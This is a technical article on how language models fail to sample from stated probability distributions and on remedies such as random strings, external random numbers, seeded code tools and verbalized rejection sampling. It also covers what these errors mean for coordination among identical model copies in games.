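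A practical test could not detect an error as small as 0.003. The full theorem adds a term for the chance variation in a finite number of replies. With 100 replies and two options, that term is about 0.14 at 95% confidence.

### Results for five models

Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on five targets, with ten batches of 100 separate calls for each target. The comparison prompt also told the models to think carefully before answering, so the improvement does not come from reasoning alone. The table gives the mean TV for a 30/70 coin and for nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others 8% each. The last row shows a computer's random number generator, whose errors come entirely from chance.

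| Model | 30/70, ordinary prompt | 30/70, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random number generator | – | 0.040 | – | 0.128 |

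With the ordinary prompt, all five models nearly always chose the more likely side of the 30/70 coin. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the random number generator. The other three improved a great deal but still had errors that chance does not explain.

DeepSeek-R1 also had an error of only 0.063 on a fair coin, so its choices changed with the instruction and stayed close to the target both times.

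QwQ-32B on the fair coin was the only one of the 25 combinations of model and target that got worse. Its error rose from 0.050 to 0.066, compared with 0.049 for the random number generator. The increase is small enough to be chance, but Misaki and Akiba found a real flaw when they looked at 1,000 of the model's replies. The string began with the digit 7 in 947 replies, and in 50 replies the model based its choice on the first character alone. Of those 50 replies, 45 had strings beginning with 7, which led to tails 43 times and heads twice. Over all 1,000 replies, this shortcut would shift the split between heads and tails by about two percentage points.

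In a further test, DeepSeek-R1 chose among 2 to 64 common English words. The string method did better than raising the temperature, putting example draws in the prompt, or having the model make 100 choices in sequence with the earlier ones listed. Using 50 paraphrased prompts with the options in random order came closest to the string method. It worked well when the target probabilities were equal, because shuffling cancels the model's preference for certain positions, but much worse when they were unequal.

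The method helped less with continuous distributions. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked to draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, the method reduced the largest gap between the actual and expected share of draws below any value from 0.22 to 0.19. With 100 draws, a perfect sampler would have an average gap of about 0.09, so the model's numbers were still clearly uneven.

A paper from March 2026 finds that some frontier models can also act at low requested rates.

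### Rock-paper-scissors against pattern-seeking programs

Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs from an online collection. The programs had access to every earlier move by both players, but the language model did not.

With the string method, the model's average score (wins minus losses) was close to zero, which is what equilibrium play earns against any opponent. Without a string, the model scored lower when prompted to follow the equilibrium strategy and vary its moves, and it consistently lost when prompted only to vary its moves and choose whatever gave it the best chance of winning.

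The model had no record of earlier games in the match, so its moves could not depend on one another, and the programs could exploit only uneven move frequencies. The result suggests that the string evened out the frequencies of the three moves, but it doesn't show that a model would stay unpredictable in a long conversation where it can see its own past choices.

### Longer strings and longer reasoning

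The formula favors long strings, but models also have to do the arithmetic correctly. In the task with nine options, Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 for strings of specific lengths.

| Characters requested | TV |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.446 |
| 16 | 0.222 |
| 24 | 0.141 |
| 32 | 0.151 |
| 64 | 0.244 |
| 128 | 0.264 |

With an eight-character string, the error was only slightly lower than the 0.458 measured with no string. It was lowest at 24 characters, where it was close to the random number generator's 0.128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the larger errors with longer strings to arithmetic mistakes, which become more likely as the calculation gets longer.

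More reasoning also helped. In a test that controlled how many tokens the model s1.1-32B spent on reasoning, it used the string method to produce 1,000 integers from 0 to 127. The integers were much more evenly spread after 30,000 tokens than after 512. This is consistent with Foster's finding that reasoning makes choices more deterministic, because extra reasoning in his experiment gave the models more opportunity to argue for one option, while here it went into making and processing a string.

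Misaki and Akiba conclude from another experiment that a model can produce high-entropy strings through reasoning alone, although reasoning cannot replace the sampler. They set the temperature to 0, so that the model always took its top-scoring token, and had it write 100 strings in sequence. The strings were harder to compress when the model reasoned for longer.

A complex string can still be predictable. The digits of π are hard to compress with ordinary software, but anyone can calculate them. The 100 strings could differ from one another because each prompt listed the earlier ones. Separate calls with the same prompt at temperature 0 would produce the same string, and therefore the same choice, apart from small computing differences. An opponent with access to the model could run the prompt first and learn the choice.

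### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that the characters are independent, but the coin-flip string above follows a pattern. After the first character, it repeats a lowercase letter, a capital, a digit and a symbol, in that order, throughout. Its nine digits are all different, which would happen about once in 275 strings if the model chose the digits independently. The string for the 30/70 coin has almost the same layout and also repeats no digit.

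Such habits can reduce the randomness of a sum. In the extreme case, a string that used each digit exactly once would always have the same total, so the sum would add no randomness to the choice. A rolling hash would still get randomness from the order of the digits.

Misaki and Akiba tested independence on 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 strings averaging about 45 characters. For pairs of characters up to three places apart, they compared how often each combination of remainders occurred with how often it would occur if the characters were independent. The total variation distance between the two distributions was at most 0.025 for division by 2, 0.028 for division by 3 and 0.065 for division by 9, so the remainders of nearby characters were close to independent.

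This supports the assumption but does not establish it, because every pair of numbers can be independent while the total is still predictable. For example, if two fair coin flips are coded as 0 and 1, and a third number is chosen from 0 and 1 to make the total even, any two of the three numbers are independent. The measured choices are stronger evidence that the sums work, since any pattern that biased the totals would appear in those choices.

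The formula is also less useful for uneven targets. To produce a 30/70 split, a model typically needs a number from 0 to 99, which it gets by taking the remainder after dividing by 100. A character that is always a digit can leave only ten of the hundred possible remainders, so its error is at least 0.9. The formula doubles this to 1.8, so each such character raises the limit instead of lowering it. A more detailed version of the theorem, based on Fourier analysis, avoids this problem but still assumes that the characters are independent.

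Another theorem by Misaki and Akiba allows each character to depend on the ones before it, as in text from a language model. It requires every possible character to have at least a small probability at each step, and it applies to a hash function drawn at random from a suitable family. A model that uses 256 and 100 because they are convenient has not chosen its hash function at random, so the theorem does not cover it. For uneven targets, the main evidence for the method is the measured frequencies.

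### A recipe from the prompt

The method in these experiments came from the prompt, which instructed the models to write a random string, base every random decision on it and use all of its content. The models worked out the arithmetic themselves, including how to divide a range of numbers to match an uneven target. Foster's prompts contained no such instructions, and reasoning did not bring any of his six models close to the stated probabilities.

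With DeepSeek-R1, a two-sentence version of the prompt worked about as well as the detailed one. But Misaki and Akiba warn that unless a reasoning model writes out its calculation, it may make up a result without using the string.

Smaller models also often lack the skill to carry out the recipe. Misaki and Akiba measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target for six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With the string method, Qwen3-1.7B's divergence on a fair coin rose from 0.021 to 0.107, about what a 90/10 split would give. Qwen3-4B improved on uneven targets but got worse on both the fair coin and an even choice among three options. Arabi and colleagues also had only limited success prompting small models.

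Size is only part of the explanation. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra training in reasoning did better on all five targets, and its divergence on the 30/70 coin fell from 0.117 to 0.002, as low as the random number generator's.

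## Random numbers supplied from outside the model

A computer program can supply the random number, so the model only has to do the arithmetic that turns it into a choice. The standard method starts with a uniform random number between 0 and 1, meaning that intervals of equal length within that range are equally likely to contain it.

### Turning one number into a choice

The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per option, each as long as that option's probability. The model then picks the option whose piece contains the supplied random number. For example, if an agent should move left with probability 20%, right with 40%, up with 30% and down with 10%, adding up the probabilities in order gives the cut points 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

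| Option | Probability | Piece of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 20% | 0 to 0.2 |
| Right | 40% | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Up | 30% | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Down | 10% | 0.9 to 1 |

A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a 40% chance of falling between 0.2 and 0.6, because that range covers 40% of the interval. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four probabilities and the number 0.3366. The model calculated the cut points, placed 0.3366 between 0.2 and 0.6, and answered "right", the option assigned to that range.

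When all options are equally likely, a shortcut is to multiply the random number by the number of options and drop the decimals. With seven colors and the random number 0.6394, the product is about 4.48, which becomes 4. Counting from zero, that is the fifth color in the list.

A supplied random number makes the task much easier. To draw directly, the model has to give "right" a probability of exactly 40%. When the prompt contains a number, only one answer is correct and the model can put all of its probability on it, so the overconfidence that ruins a direct draw does no harm.

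The model still has to do the arithmetic, and small models often can't. Gu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 on two conversions, to an evenly distributed digit and to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the p-values. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference from the target.

| Qwen3 model | Digits 0 to 9 | Normal distribution |
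|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7B | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4B | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8B | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32B | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have the same p-value for digits, 0.23, which suggests that they received the same numbers and converted them to the same digits. If so, this p-value describes the supplied numbers and gives no further information about the models.

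The normal distribution requires a harder calculation. The model has to find the value that has the given share of the distribution below it. For the number 0.025, that value is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, and Qwen3-32B found it.

A model can also use one random number to make two choices. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to draw from a mixture of two normal distributions with weights of 40% and 60%. Given 0.6394, the model chose the second distribution because the number was above 0.4. It then rescaled the interval from 0.4 to 1 to run from 0 to 1, which gave (0.6394 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 0.399, and used the result as a new uniform number to draw from the chosen distribution.

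### Simulating a random-number program

Gu and colleagues also put the code for a random-number program in the prompt, along with a seed, and asked models to work out the result without running any code. The program first computes

state = remainder of (1,103,515,245 × seed + 12,345) ÷ 2³¹

To produce a digit from 0 to 9, the generator returns the last digit of its state. With a seed of 1000, the state is 1,856,145,921, so the digit is 1.

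Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit for 21% of seeds, Qwen3-4B for 93%, Qwen3-8B for 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 94%. The normal distribution was much harder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell below 5%. That version of the program needs two uniform numbers, and it computes the second from the first state rather than from the small original seed. The models made mistakes when multiplying two nine- or ten-digit numbers.

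Even a correct simulation can produce predictable choices if the seeds are predictable. Gu and colleagues suggest seeding each call with its position in the series plus a constant, so that every call has a different seed. Their published examples use seeds between 1000 and 2023. With this program, raising the seed by one switches the digit from odd to even or from even to odd. An opponent who knows that the seeds go up by one can therefore use each digit to rule out half the possibilities for the next.

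The same problem affects numbers between 0 and 1, which the program gets by dividing the state by 2³¹. Each step in the seed adds about 0.514 to the result, minus 1 if the total passes 1, so each number can be predicted from the one before. This regularity probably explains why several models got a p-value of 1.00, which means their results were closer to perfectly even than almost any random sample would be.

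Unpredictable seeds would solve this problem, but they have to come from outside the model. When Gu and colleagues asked models to make up their own seeds, the models favored certain seeds, just as they favor certain numbers. A system that can supply an unpredictable seed could supply the random number directly, and then the model wouldn't have to do a long multiplication.

### Code tools that return the same numbers

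Many models can now write and run code, which removes the arithmetic errors. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and told them they could use code for sampling. The models wrote sensible programs that called Python's random-number functions, but the results of separate calls were still strongly biased.

Gu and colleagues suspect that the sandbox fixed the random seed, so that every run repeated the same numbers, but they did not inspect the sandbox to confirm this. The code was probably not the cause, because it set no seed and Python normally chooses a fresh one each time it starts.

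The models were then told to seed the generator with a value that changes between runs, such as the current time. Gemini 3 Pro reliably added the seeding line, and its draws followed the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes left it out, and their draws remained biased to different degrees.

A clock is also a weak source of seeds when many copies start together. Gu and colleagues expect that calls made at nearly the same time could again favor certain numbers. They propose a random-number tool that keeps its state between calls, so that each call continues the sequence instead of restarting it.

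These failures are hard to notice in a single conversation because the model writes correct code, the code returns a valid number, and the answer matches that number. The repetition is visible only across many separate calls.

### A randomizer for stated probabilities

Foster avoided the seeding problem by running the generator himself. He gave each draw its own seed, hidden from the models, so that he could replay every draw later. His prompt offered a tool that returned a uniform random number between 0 and 1, with up to four draws per decision. The tool supplied no cut points or advice about when to randomize, so the model decided whether to request a number, how to use it and what to answer.

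In the task with stated probabilities, all six models requested a random number in at least 99.5% of decisions. Their mean errors fell from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points without the tool to between 0.9 and 3.0 with it.

| Model | Mean error with tool (points) | Error of a perfect sampler | Less likely letter chosen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 179 of 960 | 166 |
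| GPT-6 Luna | 2.7 | 2.5 | 178 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0 | 2.5 | 168 of 960 | 166 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.9 | 1.3 | 663 of 3,840 | 666 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.4 | 1.3 | 667 of 3,840 | 666 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.0 | 1.3 | 667 of 3,840 | 666 |

The remaining errors are about as large as chance would produce. The tool also worked for rare actions. With a target of 1%, the three open-weight models chose the named letter in 0.8% to 1.0% of replies.

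The models almost always used the number correctly. Most chose the named letter when the number was below its stated probability. In a small share of decisions, they chose it when the number fell in the top end of the interval instead, which gives the letter the same probability. Of 16,166 decisions with a supplied number, 8 fit neither rule, but when the target is one half, every answer fits one of them.

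A model could still bias the result by choosing its rule after seeing the number. If the target is one half and the number is 0.8, one rule gives J and the other gives F, so a model that favors J could pick the rule that gives J. Gemma used the less common rule in 201 of its 480 decisions at this target, but it chose the named letter 48.5% of the time, so its choice of rule caused no visible bias. Requesting several numbers would allow similar bias, but only Qwen and Nemotron ever requested more than one, in 47 decisions across both tasks.

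In Nemotron's first run with the tool, only 85.5% of replies were valid, mainly because the model reached the length limit or formatted its requests in a way the software did not recognize. Foster reran the experiment with a higher limit and a more flexible rule for recognizing requests.

### Models that leave the tool unused

Foster offered the same tool in the matching pennies game, where the prompt states no probabilities. The table shows how often each model requested a number, averaged over both roles. The last two columns show how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff after studying half of the model's replies to each prompt.

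| Model | Requests, *k* = 2 | Requests, *k* = 4 | Requests, *k* = 8 | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99.6% | 99% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 86% | 85% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 87% | 38% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 11% | 2% | 24% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 68% | 56% | 22% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 95% | 93% | 56% | 14% |

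At *k* = 2, where the prizes favor neither action, every model nearly always requested a number. As Row's prize for one outcome grew, most models requested numbers less often, and Gemma requested one in only 7% of decisions at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8 combined. This suggests that some models treated the randomizer as a tie-breaker, although in equilibrium a player needs to randomize at every value of *k*.

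Haiku came closest to equilibrium. Its mean error over the six combinations of role and *k* fell from 17.3 to 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a perfect sampler. The opponent's estimated gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, these two models had smaller samples, and the results do not rule out that an opponent with perfect knowledge could gain as much as 14% against Haiku and 19% against Luna.

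Gemma's error rose slightly, from 18.5 to 19.1 points, but the opponent's gain against it fell by more than half. Most of this drop probably came from *k* = 2, where Gemma without the tool had always chosen the first-listed action as Row. With the tool, Gemma mixed its actions, which lowered the opponent's gain but left Gemma's overall share at 50%.

Nemotron had a different problem. It requested a number in 94% of its Column decisions at *k* = 8, yet it chose Left in 30.6% of replies instead of 12.5%. The replies without a request could account for at most about 6 percentage points of that 30.6%, so Nemotron must often have used the wrong probabilities with its random numbers. An opponent could still earn about 14% more than in equilibrium.

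Foster's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random number. The prompt that offered the tool contained an extra paragraph about randomness, which may have encouraged the models to mix, and the models could continue reasoning after each draw. Comparing replies that used the tool with replies that didn't wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the models chose when to use it.

There is little other evidence here on when models choose to randomize. According to Foster, Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* also uses random choices supplied by the system. This design can test a model's decision to randomize without requiring the model to generate the randomness.

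Foster recommends that users who already know the right probabilities state them in the prompt and supply the randomizer, since all six models handled that combination well. If the model has to choose its own strategy, he suggests checking its choice frequencies before deployment, though finding an error does not correct it.

### Accepting and rejecting coin flips

Verbalized rejection sampling, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives the model outside randomness but leaves part of the random choice to the model. A program flips a coin with known probabilities and shows the result to the model, which answers T to accept it or F to reject it. After a rejection, the program flips again. The accepted flips should follow the target distribution.

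The method adapts a standard statistical technique called rejection sampling. If the target gives outcome *x* a probability of *P*(*x*) and the program's coin gives it *Q*(*x*), the correct chance of accepting *x* is

*P*(*x*) / (*M* × *Q*(*x*))

where *M* is the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the possible outcomes. Dividing by *M* keeps every acceptance probability at or below 1.

Suppose the target is 1 with probability 70% and the program flips a fair coin. The ratios are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a 1 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a 0, so *M* is 1.4. The model should accept every 1, because 1.4/1.4 = 1, and accept a 0 with probability 0.6/1.4, or 3/7. In 700 flips, about 350 would land on each value. The model would accept all the 1s and about 150 of the 0s, so about 70% of the 500 accepted flips would be 1s.

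The model has to accept each 0 with a probability of about 43% and reject it otherwise, which is itself a mixed choice. Xiao and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it had no random-number generator, so the method seems to require the ability that models lack. A model that always took the likelier action would reject every 0 and return only 1s, as it would if it chose the likelier of 0 and 1 directly.

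That rule does help for targets closer to one half. When the target probability of a 1, *p*, is above 50%, the correct chance of accepting a 0 is (1 − *p*)/*p*. This chance is above one half when *p* is below two thirds, so the model would accept every flip and pass on the fair coin's even split.

| Target for 1 | Correct chance of accepting a 0 | Share of 1s if the model takes the likelier response | Error | Error when naming the likelier option directly |
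|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 82% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 67% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 65% | 54% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 43% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 25% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 11% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Over the 101 targets from 0% to 100% that Xiao and colleagues used, this rule would give a mean total variation distance (TV) of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a model that always names the more likely option. The coin alone would therefore remove almost half of that model's error.

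Averaged over four wordings of the target, Llama 3.1 70B's mean TV fell from 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06 with rejection sampling. A fixed response to each outcome could not produce so small an error, so the model must have varied its decisions to accept or reject. With 100 accepted flips per target, a perfect sampler would average about 0.03, so some bias probably remained. Xiao and colleagues also report substantial improvements for the other models they tested, including GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek-V3.

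Part of the explanation is that an error in how often the model accepts flips produces a smaller error in the final distribution. If the model accepts every 1 and a share *a* of the 0s, the final share of 1s is 1/(1 + *a*). With a 70% target, accepting 53% of the 0s instead of 43% lowers the final share of 1s to about 65%, so an error of 10 percentage points becomes one of about 5. The reduction is larger for targets near one half and almost disappears for very uneven ones.

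Llama 3.1 70B also varied its answers when Xiao and colleagues asked for them directly. When the target probabilities were unequal, Foster's models almost always chose the likelier option if they reasoned without a tool. If they also almost always chose the likelier of accept and reject, rejection sampling would leave their error on a 70/30 target unchanged. For such models, a uniform random number is more useful than a coin flip, because they can convert it into an answer without making another random choice.

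Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a program could produce the samples without the model. They argue that getting models to sample faithfully in ordinary language is useful in practice and scientifically informative.

### Whether the mixed strategy is the model's own

A model that uses a randomizer arguably plays the mixed strategy itself, because the definition of a mixed strategy does not specify where the randomness comes from. A person who flips a coin to decide between two actions is still mixing. Language models also depend on outside randomness when they answer directly, since the token sampler supplies it, and with a randomizer the outside draw happens earlier.

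A model given a random number still has to recognize that it should randomize, choose the probabilities, convert the number into an action and follow the result. In Foster's game, Gemma often failed to recognize that it should randomize, even though it used the tool almost perfectly when the prompt stated the probabilities. An opponent who can't see the random number faces the same odds whether the number came from a tool or from the token sampler.

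The argument against is that the model plays a pure strategy once it has the number, so all the randomness comes from the number. Foster's six models could all choose answers this way, but none could follow the stated probabilities without the tool. Their success with it therefore does not show that they can control their own output probabilities. Gu and colleagues make the same distinction, describing conversion as deterministic and concluding that direct sampling remains flawed.

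Random numbers from an outside source can also leave the model predictable. If the sandbox reuses its seed, the model's choices repeat. An opponent who can see the numbers can predict every choice, however well the model does the arithmetic.

The two answers concern different systems, a model with a randomizer and a model alone. Someone who runs a server patrol can attach a randomizer and test the model and tool together, so the model's ability without the tool may not matter. But success with a randomizer is little evidence that a model can mix without one. Foster's results support the claim that a model with a randomizer can deliberately follow stated probabilities, but not the claim that the model can do so alone.

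## What the errors mean when many copies share one policy

Copies of a model that run on the same prompt share one policy, so if one copy's choice probabilities are wrong, every copy's are wrong in the same way. This matters most when the copies need to do different things. Suppose ten copies of an agent receive the same alert, and exactly one should restart a server. They cannot communicate, and nothing in their prompts distinguishes them. Their only way to divide the work is for each copy to restart the server with some probability *p*.

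### When exactly one copy should act

The chance that a particular copy acts while the other *n* − 1 stay idle is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* copies could be the one that acts, so

P(exactly one acts) = *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The slope of this formula is *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²(1 − *np*), which is zero at *p* = 1/*n*. With ten copies, each should therefore act 10% of the time.

| Each copy acts | No copy acts | Exactly one acts | Several act |
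|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

A moderate error does limited harm. The group succeeds 38.7% of the time at best, 31.5% if the copies act half as often as they should, and 26.8% if they act twice as often. But copies with a step-function response always choose the likelier option, which here is staying idle, so none of them acts and the group always fails. TV doesn't capture this difference, because acting 20% of the time and never acting are both 0.10 from the target of 10%.

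In Foster's task, one letter had a target probability of 10%. With reasoning on and no tool, five of his six models never chose that letter, so ten copies of any of them would always fail. The sixth, Nemotron, chose it in about 2% of replies, which would give ten copies a success rate of about 17%. When Qwen answered immediately, it chose that letter 12% of the time, so ten copies would succeed 38% of the time, almost the maximum. With the randomizer, the largest mean error of any model was 3 percentage points. An error of that size in either direction would still give a success rate of 36% or 37%.

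In large groups, the success rate is close to *c*·exp(−*c*), where *c* = *np* is the average number of copies that act. The success rate therefore depends on the ratio between the actual and the correct probability, not the difference. Suppose exactly one of 200 copies should act, so the correct probability for each is 0.5%. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues trained gave a 0.5% outcome a probability of 4.1%. That error is less than 4 percentage points, but about eight copies would act on average, and the group would succeed 0.2% of the time instead of 37%.

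If the copies can see that an attempt has failed and try again, ten that mix perfectly need an average of 2.6 attempts to succeed, while copies that never act will keep failing.

### Whether the copies should mix at all

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* studies teams whose members all receive the same payoff and follow the same strategy. In its main example, two identical taxis each choose which of two groups of passengers to pick up. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared strategy is for each taxi to choose by tossing a fair coin, which earns the team 1.5 on average.

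The paper proves that in such a team, any shared strategy that beats all similar shared strategies is also an equilibrium. In the example of the ten copies, if nine act 10% of the time, the tenth can't improve the group's chance of success by changing its own strategy. If it always acts, the group succeeds when none of the nine acts, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 38.7%. If it never acts, the group succeeds when exactly one of the nine acts, which has a probability of 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, also 38.7%.

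A copy that considers only its own action therefore expects the same payoff from either choice. In Foster's game, models that had worked out the equilibrium often then argued for a single action. If all ten copies choose to stay idle, the group's success rate falls from 38.7% to zero.

However, the equilibrium is not always the right policy for copies. In another version of the taxi game, both passenger groups are large and need both taxis, so the team earns 1 if both taxis go to the same place and nothing otherwise. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it earns 0.5 on average and is the worst shared strategy. The copies should instead settle on one destination.

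Mixing can also be too risky. In a third example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. Randomizing between *b* and *c* succeeds at most 38.7% of the time, so it has a higher expected reward than always choosing *a* only if the larger reward is above 1/0.387, or about 2.6.

The paper also proves that, in a broad class of games, a team at a mixed optimum can gain if its members change in different directions, even though no member gains by changing alone. The success rate rises if one of the ten copies acts more often and the other nine act less often, and it reaches 100% when one copy always acts and the rest never do. Anything that distinguishes the copies could therefore help the team more than good mixing.

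### Why the share within one prompt counts

Two copies that must choose different options succeed with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that each copy chooses the first option. The maximum is 50%, at *p* = 1/2. The right *p* here is the share of choices on the exact prompt that both copies receive. A share pooled over several versions of a prompt makes the copies look better at separating than they are. If *p* varies between versions, the average success rate is

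2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − 2 Var(*p*)

where *p̄* is the pooled share and Var(*p*) is the variance of the share across versions.

Foster's symmetric matching pennies game shows how large the correction can be. The table uses the three open-weight models' immediate answers in the Row role, with a base prize of $100. The last column applies the formula to each of the 12 prompt versions separately and averages the results.

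| Model | Pooled share of Top | Two copies differ, from pooled share | Two copies differ, within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 48.8% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 51.7% | 50% | 44% |

Although the pooled shares are almost the same, two copies of Gemma would never make different choices, while two copies of Nemotron would do so nearly as often as two models that mixed perfectly. Nemotron also chose a letter with a 1% target more than half the time, so its result here is not evidence that it can control its mix.

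A similar correction applies when the prompt states a probability of one half. With reasoning on, Gemma chose the named letter in 70% of replies, which suggests a success rate of 42% for two copies. Calculating the rate separately for each listing order gives 50% when the named letter comes first and 10% when it comes second, an average of 30%.

The server patrol test by Gu and colleagues needs no such correction, because every call used the same prompt. Two copies choosing servers uniformly at random would pick different ones 75% of the time, compared with 42% at Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured frequencies. The same bias would do far more harm if four copies had to cover all four servers. Uniform choices would succeed 9.4% of the time, but Gemini's would succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts, because the copies would almost never choose server A or server D.

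Foster points out that shared errors could also help an opponent, who could use experience against one instance to exploit others running the same model on comparable prompts. He adds that wider use of a model would give opponents more of its choices to learn from, but he leaves open whether the biases persist from one deployment to another.

### Copies that differ because their prompts differ

The pooled share does apply if an operator gives each copy a randomly chosen version of the prompt. The randomness then comes from the operator's choice, and each copy can follow a pure strategy. An operator can do even better by setting the order of the actions deliberately. With reasoning on, Gemma always chose the first-listed action as Row in the symmetric game, so two copies given the actions in opposite orders would choose differently every time.

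In an experiment from *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to collect eight targets. They chose at the same time and could not communicate. In the competitive version, an agent collected a target only if the other agent chose a different one. In the cooperative version, both had to choose the same target.

With a plain prompt to reason and then act, the agents completed 40.7% of competitive episodes when both saw the targets in the same order. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one agent, the rate rose to 94.7%. Each agent tended to choose the most prominent target in its own list, so the two lists led to different choices. The same change reduced success in the cooperative version from 96.7% to zero. An agent that chose to mix only when the task called for it could still have coordinated.

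In a real system, small accidental differences in the copies' prompts, such as the order of search results, could spread their choices in the same way. An observer who saw only those choices might conclude that the copies were randomizing, although each copy's choice would be predictable from its prompt.

### Experiments on instances that must choose differently

Yuan and colleagues also tested what happens when nothing in the prompt distinguishes the agents. They used a longer prompt that told each agent to work out a division of labor and take its own part, and varied only the agents' labels. The table gives the share of 150 competitive episodes that each pair completed.

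| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A single difference in labels almost solved the problem, while random token sampling barely helped. Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness cannot replace a distinction between the agents. They calculate that two agents with the same probabilities could finish in four steps, the minimum, at most 27% of the time.

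That limit is less severe when the agents have ten steps. If both chose uniformly among the remaining targets, they would differ with probability 7/8 with eight targets left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. They would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. A uniform mixed strategy would have worked almost as well as labels, and the unlabeled agents failed because their choices were far from uniform. But the agents were prompted to divide the labor, not to choose randomly, so the experiment does not show whether they could have randomized if told to.

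In Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues' *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), 13 models played one-time games after learning that the other player was the same model. One of the games was an anti-coordination game, which rewards both players for choosing different actions. Scores range from −1 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, and 0 is the payoff of the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. In the simplest two-action version, with equal rewards, a score of −0.5 means the players choose different actions only 25% of the time, as they would if each gave the same action a probability of about 85%.

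OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in this game. In the same simple version, a score of 0.86 would mean that the players differed 93% of the time, far above the 50% limit for two players with the same probabilities. The two instances must therefore have used some difference between them, most likely their player numbers, since the experiment queried them as Player 1 and Player 2. The high score reflects how well they used that difference rather than how well they mixed. Sinishaw and colleagues also calculated the scores from probabilities that the models stated, so the experiment did not test whether the models could choose actions with those probabilities.

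*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests agents on the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, they deadlock and nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously without communicating, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of games for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose uniformly at random among the legal actions deadlocked in 13% of games, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

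Gemini's deadlocks fell from 90% to none in 20 games when a different prompt told the agents to vary their timing and sometimes wait a turn or two before picking up a fork. Of these experiments, this is the closest to having copies randomize when instructed, but the prompt specified no probabilities for the agents to follow. The agents also saw different parts of the table, which could have helped them act differently. A fixed rule that told even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left worked equally well.

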